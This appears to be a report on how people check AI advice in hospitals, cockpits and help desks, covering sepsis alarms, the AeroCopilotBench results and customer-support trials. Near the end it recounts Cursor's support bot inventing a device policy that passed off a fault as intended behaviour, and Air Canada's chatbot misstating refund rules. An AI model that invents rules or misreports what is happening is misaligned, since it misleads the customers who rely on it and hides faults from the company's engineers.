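Legal risk may discourage doctors from rejecting an AI's advice, even when it seems wrong. Bettelheim (2026), in *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy*, reports research suggesting that doctors who disagree with an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice case. Hospitals could reduce this pressure by making it easy for doctors to record why they disagreed, and by giving cases where doctors accepted wrong advice the same scrutiny as cases where they rejected good advice.

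Some clinics have no doctor available to check the software's advice. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (Brown and Yamoah, 2026) describes tuberculosis screening in Tanzania, where software may classify a chest X-ray without a radiologist or clinical officer reviewing the result. Further testing can correct a false alarm, but a patient whose disease is missed may go home untreated and infect others. Requiring a radiologist could still leave patients worse off, because without the software their X-rays may not be read at all. The clinic could instead set the software to refer doubtful cases for a laboratory test, and tell patients to return if their cough continues.

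### Stroke scans and sepsis alerts

When a clot blocks a large artery in the brain, doctors may be able to remove it through a thin tube, but delay lowers the patient's chances of recovery. Triage software checks the scan for a blockage and sends an alert to a specialist's phone while the hospital's usual reading continues. Martinez-Gutierrez and colleagues (2023) tested such software in *Automated Large Vessel Occlusion Detection Software and Thrombectomy Treatment Times*. Four hospitals in the Houston area switched it on at different times, in random order. Among 243 patients, the time from arrival to the start of clot removal fell by about 11 minutes. The length of the hospital stay did not change detectably.

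The alerts saved time mainly by removing what can be a long wait before the right specialist looks at the scan.

This advice is urgent, but the specialist can still check it, because the alert only prompts them to look at a particular scan now. A false alarm interrupts the specialist for a minute or two. If the software misses a blockage, a radiologist can still find it during the usual reading, as long as radiologists don't start to assume that scans without an alert are normal. The software is still a device under the FDA's criteria because it analyses an image.

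*Emergency department triaging decisions supported by artificial intelligence (AI)* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Taylor and colleagues of a tool that advises nurses on how urgently emergency patients need care. Nurses using the tool more accurately identified patients who needed critical care, and patients moved through the department faster.

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, is harder to detect because no single scan shows it. Software watches a patient's records and raises an alarm when the pattern looks dangerous. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (2021), Wong and colleagues tested a model from Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, on 38,455 hospital stays in Michigan. Per 1,000 stays, their results come to:

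| | Patients with sepsis | Patients without sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | 22 | 159 |
| No alarm | 44 | 775 |

The model missed two-thirds of the patients with sepsis, and only about one alarm in eight was right. Clinicians had given many of the 22 correctly flagged patients antibiotics promptly without the model's help. Per 1,000 stays, it flagged only about five patients whose treatment had been late. If each alarm takes five minutes to review, 181 alarms take staff 15 hours, or three hours for each of those five patients.

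Epic has since revised the model, but even a much better one would raise many false alarms, because most patients don't have sepsis. Suppose a model catches 80% of cases and wrongly flags only 10% of other patients. It would raise 53 correct alarms and 93 false ones per 1,000 stays.

Those false alarms may still be acceptable if the correct ones save lives. *Prospective, multi-site study of patient outcomes after implementation of the TREWS machine learning-based early warning system for sepsis* (Adams et al., 2022) examined a different system, used at five hospitals. After adjustment for other differences, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among patients whose clinician confirmed the alert within three hours than among those whose clinician did not. The study did not randomly assign patients to a fast or slow response, so part of the difference may exist because clinicians responded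 faster to cases that were easier to recognise and treat.

Frequent false alarms lead to *alert fatigue*, in which people start to dismiss alerts without considering them. The review *Overriding of drug safety alerts in computerized physician order entry* (van der Sijs and colleagues, 2006) found that clinicians overrode between 49% and 96% of drug safety alerts. Many of those alerts were irrelevant to the patient, so overriding them was often correct, but the habit of overriding makes it easier to dismiss an important one. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue in a clinical decision support system* (Ancker and colleagues, 2017) found that clinicians became 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional reminder during the same visit.

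Each new alert leaves doctors less attention for the others. The FDA regulates a sepsis alarm as a device but exempts a routine drug-interaction warning, even though both appear on the same doctor's screen. A regulator that examines each product separately can't tell how many alerts that doctor already gets, but the hospital can count them, and it should remove or combine weak alerts before adding another.

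### Checks for urgent and non-urgent care

The time available affects which checks a hospital should use and when it should do most of the checking.

| | Non-urgent care | Urgent care |
|---|---|---|
| Before the doctor sees the advice | The doctor writes down a few likely causes | The software shows the alert at once, with the scan or readings behind it |
| Machine checks | Document search, a second model and rules for drugs and allergies | Fast rules only, which staff have tested in advance |
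| New evidence | The doctor orders a test before starting risky treatment | The doctor uses tests already under way, and may have to treat before the results arrive |
| If nobody responds | The advice waits, and a reminder goes out | The alert goes to a second person, and usual care continues |
| What the hospital measures | Later diagnoses, follow-up calls and the effect of doctors' edits | Minutes saved, missed cases and false alarms for each patient helped |

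The hospital can put most of its effort into reviewing individual cases when care is not urgent, but for urgent care it has to do more of the work before anyone uses the software. Staff can run a sepsis model for several weeks without showing its alarms to the treating doctors, compare the alarms with the patients' final diagnoses, and choose a threshold that produces no more alarms than they can review. They should repeat the test when the supplier changes the model, because doctors won't have time to discover new weaknesses during an emergency.

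A case can also become urgent before the doctor reads the software's advice. A blood test may show that the family doctor's tired patient has a dangerously high potassium level, which can stop the heart. If the software adds the result to a report for next week's appointment, the doctor will have time to review it, but the patient may need treatment the day the result arrives. The laboratory should telephone the doctor as soon as it has the result, whether or not the software has finished its list of diagnoses.

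## Aviation: analysing faults in flight and on the ground

A doctor who doubts a recommendation can often order another test or call a colleague. Airline pilots have only the sensors already on board, and one pilot has to keep flying while the other deals with the fault. Unlike most doctors, though, they have an approved written procedure for nearly every fault the manufacturer foresaw, so a pilot or a simple program can check the advice against it.

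### How crews handle a fault today

Sensors measure temperatures, pressures, vibration and the positions of valves and switches. A monitoring computer compares the readings with fixed limits and shows an alert when one is outside them. The alert is usually red if the crew must act at once and amber if they can wait a little. When several systems fail together, the computer lists the most urgent fault first. It also holds back many minor alerts during take-off, when a distraction could do more harm than the fault.

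The *pilot flying* controls the aircraft's path, while the *pilot monitoring* watches the instruments and operates most of the switches. In a few emergencies pilots have no time to look anything up, so they learn the first actions by heart. *AeroCopilotBench* (Yuan, Wu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the handbook of the Cessna 172S, a small single-engine aircraft, in which these actions are printed in bold. If the engine fails just after take-off with the flaps up, the first action is to fly at 70 knots, so that the aircraft glides and doesn't stall.

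For other faults, pilots follow a checklist on a screen or in a printed handbook and then decide how to continue the flight. According to *Beyond Recommendations* (Zhang, Feger and colleagues, 2024), many airlines teach pilots to make such decisions using FOR-DEC, which stands for facts, options, risks and benefits, decision, execution and check. The hyphen stands for a pause to reflect. The crew can also radio the airline's engineers for help, and other engineers look for the cause after the plane lands.

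A checklist usually starts from something the pilots can see, such as low oil pressure, and often leads to a safe response without identifying the cause. Engineers need to know the cause to decide which part to replace. A system that ranks possible causes is therefore often more useful on the ground than in the air. Waller's November 2025 slides, *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, list troubleshooting support as a use for AI in maintenance. Their examples for flight are visual tasks, such as detecting other aircraft.

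### From seconds to days

| Time to act | Example | What people do now | What AI advice could add |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds | An engine fails during take-off | Carry out a decision made beforehand and actions learned by heart | Almost nothing that anyone could review |
| Minutes | A slow hydraulic leak | Follow a checklist | The right checklist, and any reading that contradicts the crew's view |
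| Tens of minutes | The aircraft may have to land elsewhere | Compare airports and consult the airline and air traffic control | A comparison of runways, weather and fuel |
| Hours or days | An engineer has to find the cause | Inspect, test and replace parts | A ranked list of causes, with evidence and suggested tests |

Before take-off, the pilots of an airliner calculate a speed called V1. If an engine fails before the aircraft reaches V1, they stop, but if it fails later, they take off, because the remaining runway may be too short to stop on. At 140 knots the aircraft covers 72 metres a second, so if a system took two seconds to recommend stopping, the aircraft would travel 144 metres before the pilots could read the recommendation. They don't need advice at this point because they have already calculated V1.

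*AviationLMM* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a single large AI model for civil aviation that would combine radio speech, radar tracks, sensor readings, video and text. Nobody has built it yet. In the cockpit, it would act as a "virtual co-pilot" and give alerts within 100 to 500 milliseconds. It would have 1 to 10 seconds to respond when managing aircraft on the ground at an airport, and maintenance data could wait to be processed in batches.

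The paper doesn't explain the basis for its half-second limit in the cockpit. That limit is sensible for a warning that only has to get the pilot's attention, and conventional alerting software can already meet it. But the virtual co-pilot would also supply procedure steps and explanations, which take a pilot much longer to read. The crew with the slow hydraulic leak had minutes to spare, so they would have gained little from getting an answer that quickly. The limit would also rule out models such as GPT-6 Astra, which takes at least three seconds to begin answering.

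The need for speed also limits where the model can run. AviationLMM's general design sends data to regional computing centres for heavy processing, but for the cockpit it relies on computers on the aircraft, which have less room and power. It would make more sense for conventional software to raise the alarm at once and for a slower model to add an explanation if the crew has time for one.

### Two emergencies

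On 8 January 1989, a British Midland Boeing 737-400 was climbing on a flight from London to Belfast when a fan blade broke in the left engine. The pilots felt strong vibration and smelled smoke. They throttled back the right engine, and the vibration and smoke seemed to fade. About two minutes after the blade broke, they shut the right engine down. The damaged left engine kept running at low power during the descent, but it failed when they needed more thrust to reach the runway at East Midlands Airport. The aircraft hit a motorway embankment near Kegworth, and 47 of the 126 people on board died.

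There was evidence that the fault was in the left engine. A gauge showed high vibration there, but the gauge was small, and many pilots had learned on older aircraft not to trust such gauges. Some passengers and cabin crew saw flames coming from the engine, but nobody told the pilots. The pilots had about 17 minutes between the shutdown and the crash. The captain began to go back over what had happened, but was interrupted by radio calls.

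A system that put "left engine damaged" at the top of a list might not have helped, because the pilots already had an explanation and the fading vibration seemed to confirm it. An advisory system has to detect the crew's mistake as well as the fault, so it needs data on what the crew is doing. The check can be simple. If one engine is vibrating and a pilot starts to shut down the other, the display should warn of the conflict before the pilot cuts off the fuel, and again afterwards if the pilot goes ahead, since the crew may still be able to restart the good engine.

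Suppose that crews choose the wrong engine in 10 of every 1,000 shutdowns, and that the program catches 9 of these but also wrongly flags 1% of the correct shutdowns. It would then give about 10 false warnings for every 9 true ones. Nearly half of its warnings would be right, compared with one in eight for the sepsis alarm, and a false warning takes the crew only a few seconds to dismiss.

On 4 November 2010, an engine of a Qantas Airbus A380 burst a few minutes after take-off from Singapore, and fragments cut through wiring, fuel tanks and hydraulic lines. The monitoring system displayed more than 40 messages, many with a procedure to follow. Most were correct, but there were too many for a crew to absorb. Five pilots happened to be in the cockpit, and they still needed about 50 minutes to work through the procedures.

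The pilots didn't follow every instruction from the system. They rejected an instruction to move fuel between tanks to balance the aircraft because they no longer trusted the damaged fuel system. The captain, Richard de Crespigny, later described asking which systems still worked instead of which had failed. The pilots tested how the aircraft handled, calculated that it could stop with roughly 100 metres of runway to spare, and landed nearly two hours after take-off. All 469 people on board survived.

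One more message at the right moment might have saved the Kegworth flight, whereas another list of possible faults would only have added to the Qantas crew's work. A language model might have helped the Qantas crew by grouping the messages under a common cause or listing which systems still worked, and they had time to wait for it. But no engineer had written a procedure for that combination of damage, so nobody could have tested the model's summary against an approved answer.

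### Emergency procedures from memory

AeroCopilotBench tests whether language models can carry out emergency procedures in a simulated cockpit. The model acts as the pilot monitoring. It can read instruments and set switches while an imaginary captain flies. Yuan and colleagues wrote 73 tasks from the handbooks of two light aircraft, the Cessna 172S and the twin-engine Piper PA-44-180. The tasks include engine failures, fires, electrical faults and landing gear that won't extend.

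Each of 12 models tried every task three times. A run counted as a success only if the model achieved all the procedure's goals and broke none of its safety rules at any point. For example, a run failed if the model shut down the working engine, even if it then restarted it.

| Model | Successful runs | Tasks with three successes out of three | Runs with no safety violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6-sol | 72.6% | 53.4% | 97.3% |
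| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 59.4% | 42.5% | 99.5% |
| Qwen3.7-Max | 58.9% | 50.7% | 90.4% |
| GLM-5.1 | 53.0% | 41.1% | 96.3% |
| Qwen3.5-122B (lowest score) | 12.3% | 2.7% | 79.9% |

If GPT-5.6-sol had the same 72.6% chance of success in every run of every task, it would succeed in all three runs on 0.726³, or 38%, of the tasks. The actual figure is higher because the model is reliable on some tasks and weak on others. It still failed at least once on nearly half of all tasks.

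Across the 12 models, 1,604 runs failed. In two-thirds of these, the model achieved the most important results but left out other required steps. In nearly all the rest, it missed an important result. Only 20 runs failed purely because the model broke a safety rule. When GPT-5.6-sol left out a step, it usually carried out the same step in another run of the same task, although the researchers counted only 25 such omissions.

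The benchmark tests how well a model acts from memory, which is harder than giving advice with the handbook open. Its scores therefore don't show how good the models' advice would be. Yuan and colleagues told the models to recall the procedures from their own knowledge and gave them neither the emergency checklists nor a way to look them up. An airline would not ask a pilot to work through a long checklist from memory. The models also operated the switches themselves, so no pilot could notice a missing step.

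In another respect, the test is easier than a real emergency. The simulated aircraft's state changes only when the model sets a control, so a slow model is not penalised. GPT-5.6-sol needed an average of 13.4 turns per task. If each turn took 37 seconds, which is how long the newer GPT-6 Astra takes to begin an answer at high effort, a task would last more than eight minutes, a delay that a crew might accept for a failed alternator but not for a fire.

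The most useful finding concerns mistakes that sounded reasonable. Yuan and colleagues examined the written reasoning of four models and found the same wrong ideas in several of them:

| Emergency | What the models did | Their reason | What the handbook requires |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical fire, Cessna | Opened the cabin vents while the fire warning was still on | To clear the smoke | Open the vents only once the fire is out |
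| Voltage too high, Cessna | Left a group of electronics switched on | To keep navigation and radio working | Switch that group off |
| Engine fire, Piper | Closed the flap that controls cooling air | To starve the fire | Open the flap |

A second language model would be a poor check on these common-cause errors because it may well agree with the first, but anyone who consults the right page of the handbook can spot them at once. GPT-5.6-sol succeeded in 40% of runs in the four kinds of emergency where such errors were common, compared with 80% on other tasks that the weakest models had found equally hard.

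Knowledge of one aircraft can mislead a model about another. GPT-5.6-sol completed every run of the Cessna engine fire but only 8% of runs of the Piper engine fire, although there were only two Cessna tasks and four Piper tasks. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which would probably score higher overall. But across the 12 models tested, success rose with general ability only about a third as fast in emergencies where the models shared mistakes as on the other tasks. Giving a model the correct checklist may therefore help more than replacing it with a newer model.

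### Choosing where to land

A diversion, which means landing somewhere other than the planned destination, usually leaves more time for advice than a fire does. Zhang and colleagues tested four versions of a diversion assistant with 32 professional pilots in a flight simulator, eight pilots for each version:

- a table of nearby airports with no AI support
- recommendations, which marked up to three airports once an emergency began
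- continuous support, which used colours throughout the flight to point out problems such as strong crosswinds but recommended nothing
- continuous support during normal flight, with recommendations in an emergency

The "AI" was a scoring formula that the researchers tuned by hand, without machine learning, but it weighed so many criteria that a pilot could hardly work out why it scored one airport higher than another.

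In one scenario, a power failure closed Hamburg airport about an hour before landing. The system favoured Hanover, the usual alternative, but didn't take into account that many other flights to Hamburg would also divert there. In the real event behind the scenario, Hanover had filled up. The researchers had told the pilots that the system used only the information in its table, which didn't include traffic.

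| Version | Pilots who chose Hanover without considering the traffic |
|---|---|
| No AI | 1 of 8 |
| Recommendations | 6 of 8 |
| Continuous support | 4 of 8 |
| Both | 3 of 8 |

Only the difference between recommendations and no AI was statistically significant, and groups of eight are too small to measure it well. The risk was six times as high with recommendations, but the plausible range is from slightly lower than without AI to 39 times as high. The coloured hints also seem to have misled some pilots. The system marked slightly wet runways at Berlin and other airports in red, and several pilots found the red hard to ignore even though they considered the runways safe.

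These pilots weren't in a hurry. They took about as long to decide with each version, yet most of those who saw recommendations overlooked a traffic problem that seven of the eight pilots without AI avoided or never had to face. Four other pilots had raised this problem unprompted in the earlier planning session. Spare time helps only if pilots use it to consider factors that aren't on the screen.

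After an engine failure, pilots with AI recommendations chose an airport about 85 seconds sooner than those with no AI, pilots with continuous support 99 seconds sooner, and pilots with both 119 seconds sooner. The evidence for recommendations alone was weaker. When a passenger had a heart attack over the sea, pilots with both were about 82 seconds faster than those with recommendations alone. Several pilots said they had used the quiet part of the flight to pick an airport in case something urgent happened, so the recommendation only confirmed their plan. This may explain the difference, though it could also be due to chance.

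Continuous support thus lets pilots do part of the review before an emergency, when they have plenty of time. But this preparation can go out of date. In the engine-failure scenario, pilots spent several minutes securing the engine, and by then the aircraft had moved, so they had to look at the airports again. In the Hamburg scenario, they had prepared for an urgent landing but needed something else.

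Having everything in one place mattered more to the pilots than recommendations did, and 30 of the 32 named it as the main benefit. Seventeen wanted to know what the figures covered, for example whether the remaining fuel included the final reserve. One pilot compared the system to a captain, who should ask for the first officer's opinion before giving their own, because a first officer who hears the captain's choice first will probably agree with it.

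### Finding the cause on the ground

After landing, an engineer has time for a full diagnosis. In *An Intelligent Fault Diagnosis Method for General Aviation Aircraft*, Wei, Hu and colleagues (2026) simulated 19 engine faults in a Cessna 172P, including cracked cylinders and oil leaks. Their method takes 30 seconds of sensor readings and subtracts the readings expected from a healthy engine in the same conditions. A small neural network then identifies the fault from the differences.

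Wei and colleagues calculated the healthy readings in two ways. A full simulation of the flight took 1.9 seconds and gave a score of about 96 out of 100 on a measure that combines missed faults and false alarms. A neural network that predicts the readings took 0.44 seconds and scored less than one point lower. They suggest using the slower method on the ground and the faster one for monitoring in flight. But both need the 30 seconds of readings first, so the faster method shortens the wait only from about 32 seconds to about 30.

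The scores would probably be lower on a real aircraft. In the full simulation, the faulty and healthy flights contain identical random sensor noise, which cancels out when the method subtracts one from the other. A real aircraft has no matching healthy flight with the same noise to subtract. Most of the mistakes were in telling a healthy engine from one that needed maintenance, which a mechanic would want to know when planning the week's work.

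A language model from the Chinese company DeepSeek then wrote a report for the engineer. For some reports, the model could use a *failure mode and effects analysis*, a standard engineering document that lists how each part can fail, what effects each failure has and which sensors will detect it. The researchers compared these reports with ones the model wrote without the document, and with ones produced from a fixed template without a language model.

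| Report | Steps from fault to symptoms that it covered | Rate of unsupported statements |
|---|---|---|
| Language model alone | 34% | 15% |
| Language model with failure-mode knowledge | 71% | 12% |
| Fixed template | 95% | 5% |

The added knowledge doubled the share of the causal chain that the language model explained, but the template explained even more of it. The template also scored higher on the other two measures, agreement with the sensor evidence and with the diagnosis. Wei and colleagues argue that only the language model can connect effects across systems or explain why an expected symptom is missing. They give examples but didn't measure this. An engineer who wants the standard facts about a known fault is better off with the template, and could turn to a language model for questions the template doesn't answer.

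Another weakness of the test is that the failure-mode knowledge came from the same engine description that the researchers used to create the faults. Every fault in the test was therefore already explained in that description, while real engines also fail in ways that nobody has listed.

An engineer can check a system's advice by running new tests while the aircraft is on the ground. If the system attributes a low oil pressure reading to a broken sensor, the engineer can fit a new sensor and run the engine. If the reading is still low, the advice was wrong, and the engineer has found this out before the aircraft takes off.

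### What European regulators want to see

The EU AI Act leaves civil aircraft to aviation law, so EASA has to write matching requirements there. In November 2025 it published NPA 2025-07, a notice of proposed amendment setting out its general specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation. Halldale's *Amazon is Shaping Your AI Training Framework* reports that the consultation ran until February and that the group behind the draft included the US Federal Aviation Administration, Boeing and Amazon.

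The proposal doesn't yet specify which existing rules will change for aircraft makers or airlines. EASA planned a second proposal for 2026 to apply the general framework to each branch of aviation (Bailey, 2025, *EASA Opens First Artificial Intelligence Consultation*). When EASA described its AI work to a conference of aviation authorities in September 2026, it listed the first proposal but not the second.

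The evidence EASA requires depends on the system's level and on the safety risk. For Level 1, which covers advice, the framework calls for evidence on several points:

- what the system is for, which decisions it may influence and what nobody should use it for
- how it performs in normal, abnormal and borderline conditions, with data that represent its real use
- whether users get explanations that suit the situation and understand the system's limits
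- whether the role it gives people is realistic when something goes wrong
- how the operator will notice if performance gets worse in service

The fourth point matters most for fault advice. A developer who relies on the pilot to catch errors should have to show that a pilot with a failed engine has the time and information to do so.

At Level 2, where the system itself decides or acts, it still needs to give good explanations, but the developer also has to settle how the pilot and the system share authority, how the pilot learns what the system is doing, and how the pilot can override it and recover. A system that recommends the checklist for a left engine fire is at Level 1. If it also shuts off the fuel once the pilot agrees, it is at Level 2, and the developer has to show what happens if the valve sticks halfway or the pilot agreed by mistake.

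Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* quotes EASA on two further limits. The framework initially restricts how critical an AI system's function may be. It also bars safety-related systems from learning in service, so developers have to train them beforehand and introduce each update through a controlled process. This makes testing far more useful, because the version used in the cockpit is the same one that passed the tests.

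The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, wants stricter rules. It told Halldale that people must remain the only decision-makers, that regulators shouldn't give AI even limited authority in safety-critical work, and that "black box" systems are unsuitable for such work. Leaving every decision to people is reasonable for fault diagnosis, where pilots usually have minutes, but it would be harder to defend when the pilot is unconscious and the aircraft is heading for the ground. A strict ban on black box systems would exclude most neural networks. EASA asks for explanations that fit the task, so it could accept a network whose inner workings are obscure if a pilot can check its output.

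Airlines may be limited to advisory AI systems for some time. Andrew Mitchell, head of training at the flight school FTE Jerez, told Halldale that EASA does not expect to approve any Level 2 system before 2035.

### Checks for the cockpit and the hangar

The safest way to use a language model in the cockpit is to let it choose an approved procedure but not write one. The model could read the alerts and suggest a page from that aircraft's handbook, and the display would show the manufacturer's text word for word. This would prevent the model from adding a plausible step, such as closing the Piper's cooling flap. It could still choose the wrong page, so the display should also show the readings behind the choice.

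A conventional program can then follow the procedure, comparing the switch positions with the checklist and pointing out any step the crew has missed. The models in AeroCopilotBench missed steps more often than anything else, and tired pilots can miss them too. Such a program is also easier to test than a second language model. But it should warn the crew without blocking them. The Qantas pilots had good reason to leave the fuel alone, and a program that held up the rest of the checklist until they moved it would have made their situation worse.

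Because pilots have little time to find errors in flight, developers have to find most of them beforehand. By the 3/n rule, 30,000 independent and representative trials without a failure support only a failure rate below one in 10,000. A hospital would struggle to run that many, since doctors would have to judge each answer. In aviation, the handbook defines the correct actions, so a computer can score thousands of simulated emergencies overnight. AeroCopilotBench already works this way, although its 73 tasks are far too few to approve a system for flight.

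The trials should include broken sensors, several faults at once, and crews who have already started the wrong checklist. If every simulated pilot understands the problem correctly from the start, the trials can't show whether the system would have helped at Kegworth. Developers should also put real pilots in the simulator, give them some deliberately wrong advice, and count how often they follow it.

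Messages on cockpit displays have to be short, because a pilot who is reading isn't watching the instruments. A 100-word explanation takes 25 seconds to read, while "Left engine vibrating, right engine normal" takes less than two. The crew can press a button to see the longer explanation once they have finished the urgent steps.

When a decision can wait tens of minutes, someone on the ground can help check it. An engineer at the airline's base, who doesn't have to fly the aircraft at the same time, can compare the advice with the maintenance history or ask a specialist who knows the engine. The system should send the raw readings along with its conclusion, because an engineer who sees only "probably a faulty sensor" has no basis for disagreeing. The radio link may fail, so the crew must be able to land safely without a reply from the ground.

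In the hangar, the system can reason for an hour and compare several models, and the engineer can remove the suspect part and inspect it. But the engineer also has a deadline if the aircraft is due to leave at six in the morning. Airlines have an approved list of equipment that may be out of order at departure. A faulty sensor may sometimes be on that list, but a failing oil pump is not, so the engineer needs a test result showing that only the sensor is faulty before signing the aircraft off.

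## Help desks: suggested answers and suggested fixes

A wrong reply to a customer rarely endangers anyone, and the company can often correct it the next day. But a large help desk handles thousands of conversations a day, so nobody can check each one as closely as an aircraft engineer checks a suspect oil pump. The mistakes that get caught depend mainly on who sees the AI's output first.

| Arrangement | Example | Who can stop a mistake |
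|---|---|---|
| Suggestion to a support agent | The agent edits a drafted reply and sends it | The agent, before the customer sees it |
| Answer sent straight to the customer | A chatbot explains the refund rules | Only the customer, who may not know the rules |
| Action by the system | The software pays a refund or resets a password | An agent with a veto, or a limit that the company set beforehand |

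Sending an answer straight to a customer is an autonomous action, because no employee approves the message. It is the last of the four steps from advice to action, where nobody has a veto. The answer resembles advice in that the customer still decides whether to book the flight or return the shoes. But doctors and pilots have the training to question a recommendation, while customers usually ask because they don't know the answer, and they have good reason to believe what a company tells them about its own rules.

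### Suggestions to support agents

*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) studied 5,172 support agents at a large American company that sells business software to small firms. Most of the agents worked in the Philippines and answered technical questions in chats that lasted about 40 minutes. The AI tool, which used OpenAI's GPT-3, suggested replies and linked to the company's internal documents. Agents could use, change or ignore the suggestions.

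The company introduced the tool gradually, mostly between autumn 2020 and early 2021, because it had only two trainers and a limited budget. In any given month, some agents had the tool while their teammates did not. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared how each agent's work changed after getting the tool with how other agents' work changed over the same period. This removes the effect of lasting differences in skill and of events that affect everybody, such as tax season. The comparison is weaker than a randomised trial because managers chose who got the tool first. However, agents picked at random for a small pilot improved by a similar amount.

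With the tool, agents resolved 0.30 more problems an hour, 15% above the earlier average of 1.97. The least skilled fifth of agents improved by 36%, while the most skilled fifth had no detectable gain. New agents with the tool did as well after two months as agents without it did after more than six.

Most of the gain was in speed. Chats were 3.7 minutes shorter and agents handled more of them at once, but the share of problems they resolved and their customers' satisfaction hardly changed. Among the most skilled agents, both measures fell slightly. These agents followed the suggestions more often as the months passed, and they may have accepted adequate ones when they could have written something better.

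Agents followed 38% of suggestions on average, so they weren't approving everything automatically, but the figure doesn't measure how well they spotted wrong suggestions.

Agents in the study apparently learned from the tool. When it broke down, those who had used it for several months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, especially if they had followed its suggestions closely. But the breakdowns were rare, and the researchers could measure only how long those chats took, not how well the agents answered.

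Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, ran a randomised trial with 5,940 agents at Taobao, Alibaba's Chinese shopping site. All had less than a year's experience, and about half got an assistant that suggested a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a solution. Those agents identified problems 7.9% faster, and their average rating rose by 0.042 on a five-point scale. They used the suggestions in only about a fifth of chats, and the estimated effect of using them was around four times as large.

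However, customers came back with the same problem within three days just as often, after nearly 40% of chats. A company that looked only at ratings would think the assistant had improved its answers, when it may only have made the conversations more pleasant.

Agents sent suggestions unchanged about three times as often as they edited them, and the unchanged share grew during the four weeks. The design favoured acceptance, because agents could send a suggestion with one click but had to copy it into the chat box to edit it. Customers also wrote shorter messages and uploaded fewer pictures. This saves everyone time if the diagnosis is right, but a photo of the damaged parcel might have exposed a wrong diagnosis.

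The agents with the best earlier ratings received lower ratings when they used the assistant, and more of their customers came back, possibly because the agents spent longer in other chats between replies. Both studies therefore suggest giving these tools to novices first. But novices are also the least likely to recognise a wrong suggestion about an unusual case, so they need a quick way to ask an experienced colleague.

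### Two answers that nobody reviewed

In November 2022, after a grandmother's death, Jake Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. According to its reply, customers who had already travelled could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue date. The reply linked to the airline's actual policy, which didn't allow applications after travel. Moffatt bought two full-price tickets, applied for the reduction and didn't get it.

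In the small-claims case *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal ordered the airline to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website.

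Air Canada also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information on the linked page. The tribunal replied that customers have no reason to know which part of a company's website is accurate, and shouldn't have to check one part against another. So a company can't count on avoiding liability just because customers could have checked its chatbot's answers. The decision doesn't bind other courts. The airline never explained what kind of chatbot it used, so the case may not have involved a language model, but the reasoning would be the same either way.

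Moffatt had also spoken to an Air Canada employee by telephone on the day of the first booking. The employee gave an approximate price for the reduced fare, but there was no evidence that they discussed applying for it after the trip. The employee could have corrected the chatbot's mistake but had no way of knowing about it.

In April 2025, users of the AI coding tool Cursor found that it logged them out when they switched between devices. Customers who asked about it got an email from "Sam", an AI system, saying that this was intended. According to eWeek, the email cited "one device per subscription as a core security feature", but Cursor had no such rule.

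According to Goldman's *A customer support AI went rogue* (2025), the story spread among programmers, some of whom reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a co-founder of the company, apologised and said it was investigating a fault that logged users out. Slashdot's *Cursor AI's Own Support Bot Hallucinated Its Usage Policy* quotes Truell as saying that the company had refunded the user who raised the problem and now labelled AI replies to support emails.

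Labels are fair to customers, but they don't make the answers more accurate. The invented rule also did harm that a label wouldn't have prevented, because it presented a fault as a policy. A customer who believes such an answer has no reason to write again, so the engineers hear less about the fault. A company that judges its support by repeat contacts also counts the case as solved.

### Answers tied to the policy text

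A help desk has written rules for refunds, deadlines and subscriptions, so its software can use them much as a cockpit display can use the manufacturer's checklist. The company keeps one approved copy of each policy. When a question arrives, the system finds the relevant passage in those copies and shows it word for word. The language model writes only the sentences around it. An ordinary program then checks that the quoted passage appears in the current version. If the search finds nothing relevant, a person answers.

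This would probably have stopped Cursor's reply, because there was no policy to quote. In the Air Canada case, the correct text was one click away, and showing it in the answer would have let the customer see the contradiction before booking.

The check doesn't catch every problem. The model can select a genuine passage that doesn't apply, such as the rule for business customers, or add a misleading sentence beside it. The policy may also not cover the customer's case. When a policy changes, somebody has to withdraw the old copy and rerun a set of test questions, or the system will keep quoting and citing outdated rules, such as last year's deadline.

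The tool that Brynjolfsson and colleagues studied gave no suggestion when it had too little training data on a topic. This does little harm when a human agent is handling the conversation, because the agent writes the reply. A chatbot that talks directly to customers needs a person to take over in those cases.

### Handing the conversation to a person

*Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised experiment that Alibaba ran in August 2024 with 647 Taobao support workers. For about half of them, an AI system handled a small set of standard problems by itself. These workers supervised the AI's chats, could take over at any point and continued to handle all other chats. A separate program monitored the AI's chats and alerted the worker when it detected trouble.

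Chats of the kind the AI could handle became 16.8% shorter, and customers were no more likely to return with the same problem. But ratings for these chats fell by 0.41 points on a five-point scale. Ratings for the workers' other chats rose by 0.09 points, apparently because the workers could give them more attention.

Wang and colleagues then grouped the 11,069 AI-started chats by how they ended and compared each group with similar chats that people had handled from the beginning.

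| What happened | Share of AI chats | Length | Repeat contacts | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The program detected a problem beyond the AI's ability | 44.1% | 19% longer | No clear change | No clear change |
| The program detected a frustrated customer | 8.6% | 41% longer | 6 percentage points higher | 0.93 lower |
| The worker took over without a prompt | 12.3% | 10% longer | 3 points lower, but uncertain | 0.52 lower |
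| The AI finished alone | 35.0% | 65% shorter | No clear change | 0.86 lower |

Nearly two-thirds of the chats therefore needed a person, even though Alibaba had selected only standard problems. Current models would probably finish more of them alone. The low ratings for chats that the AI finished alone are hard to interpret, because those customers were no more likely to come back. Wang and colleagues suspect that customers disliked how the AI communicated.

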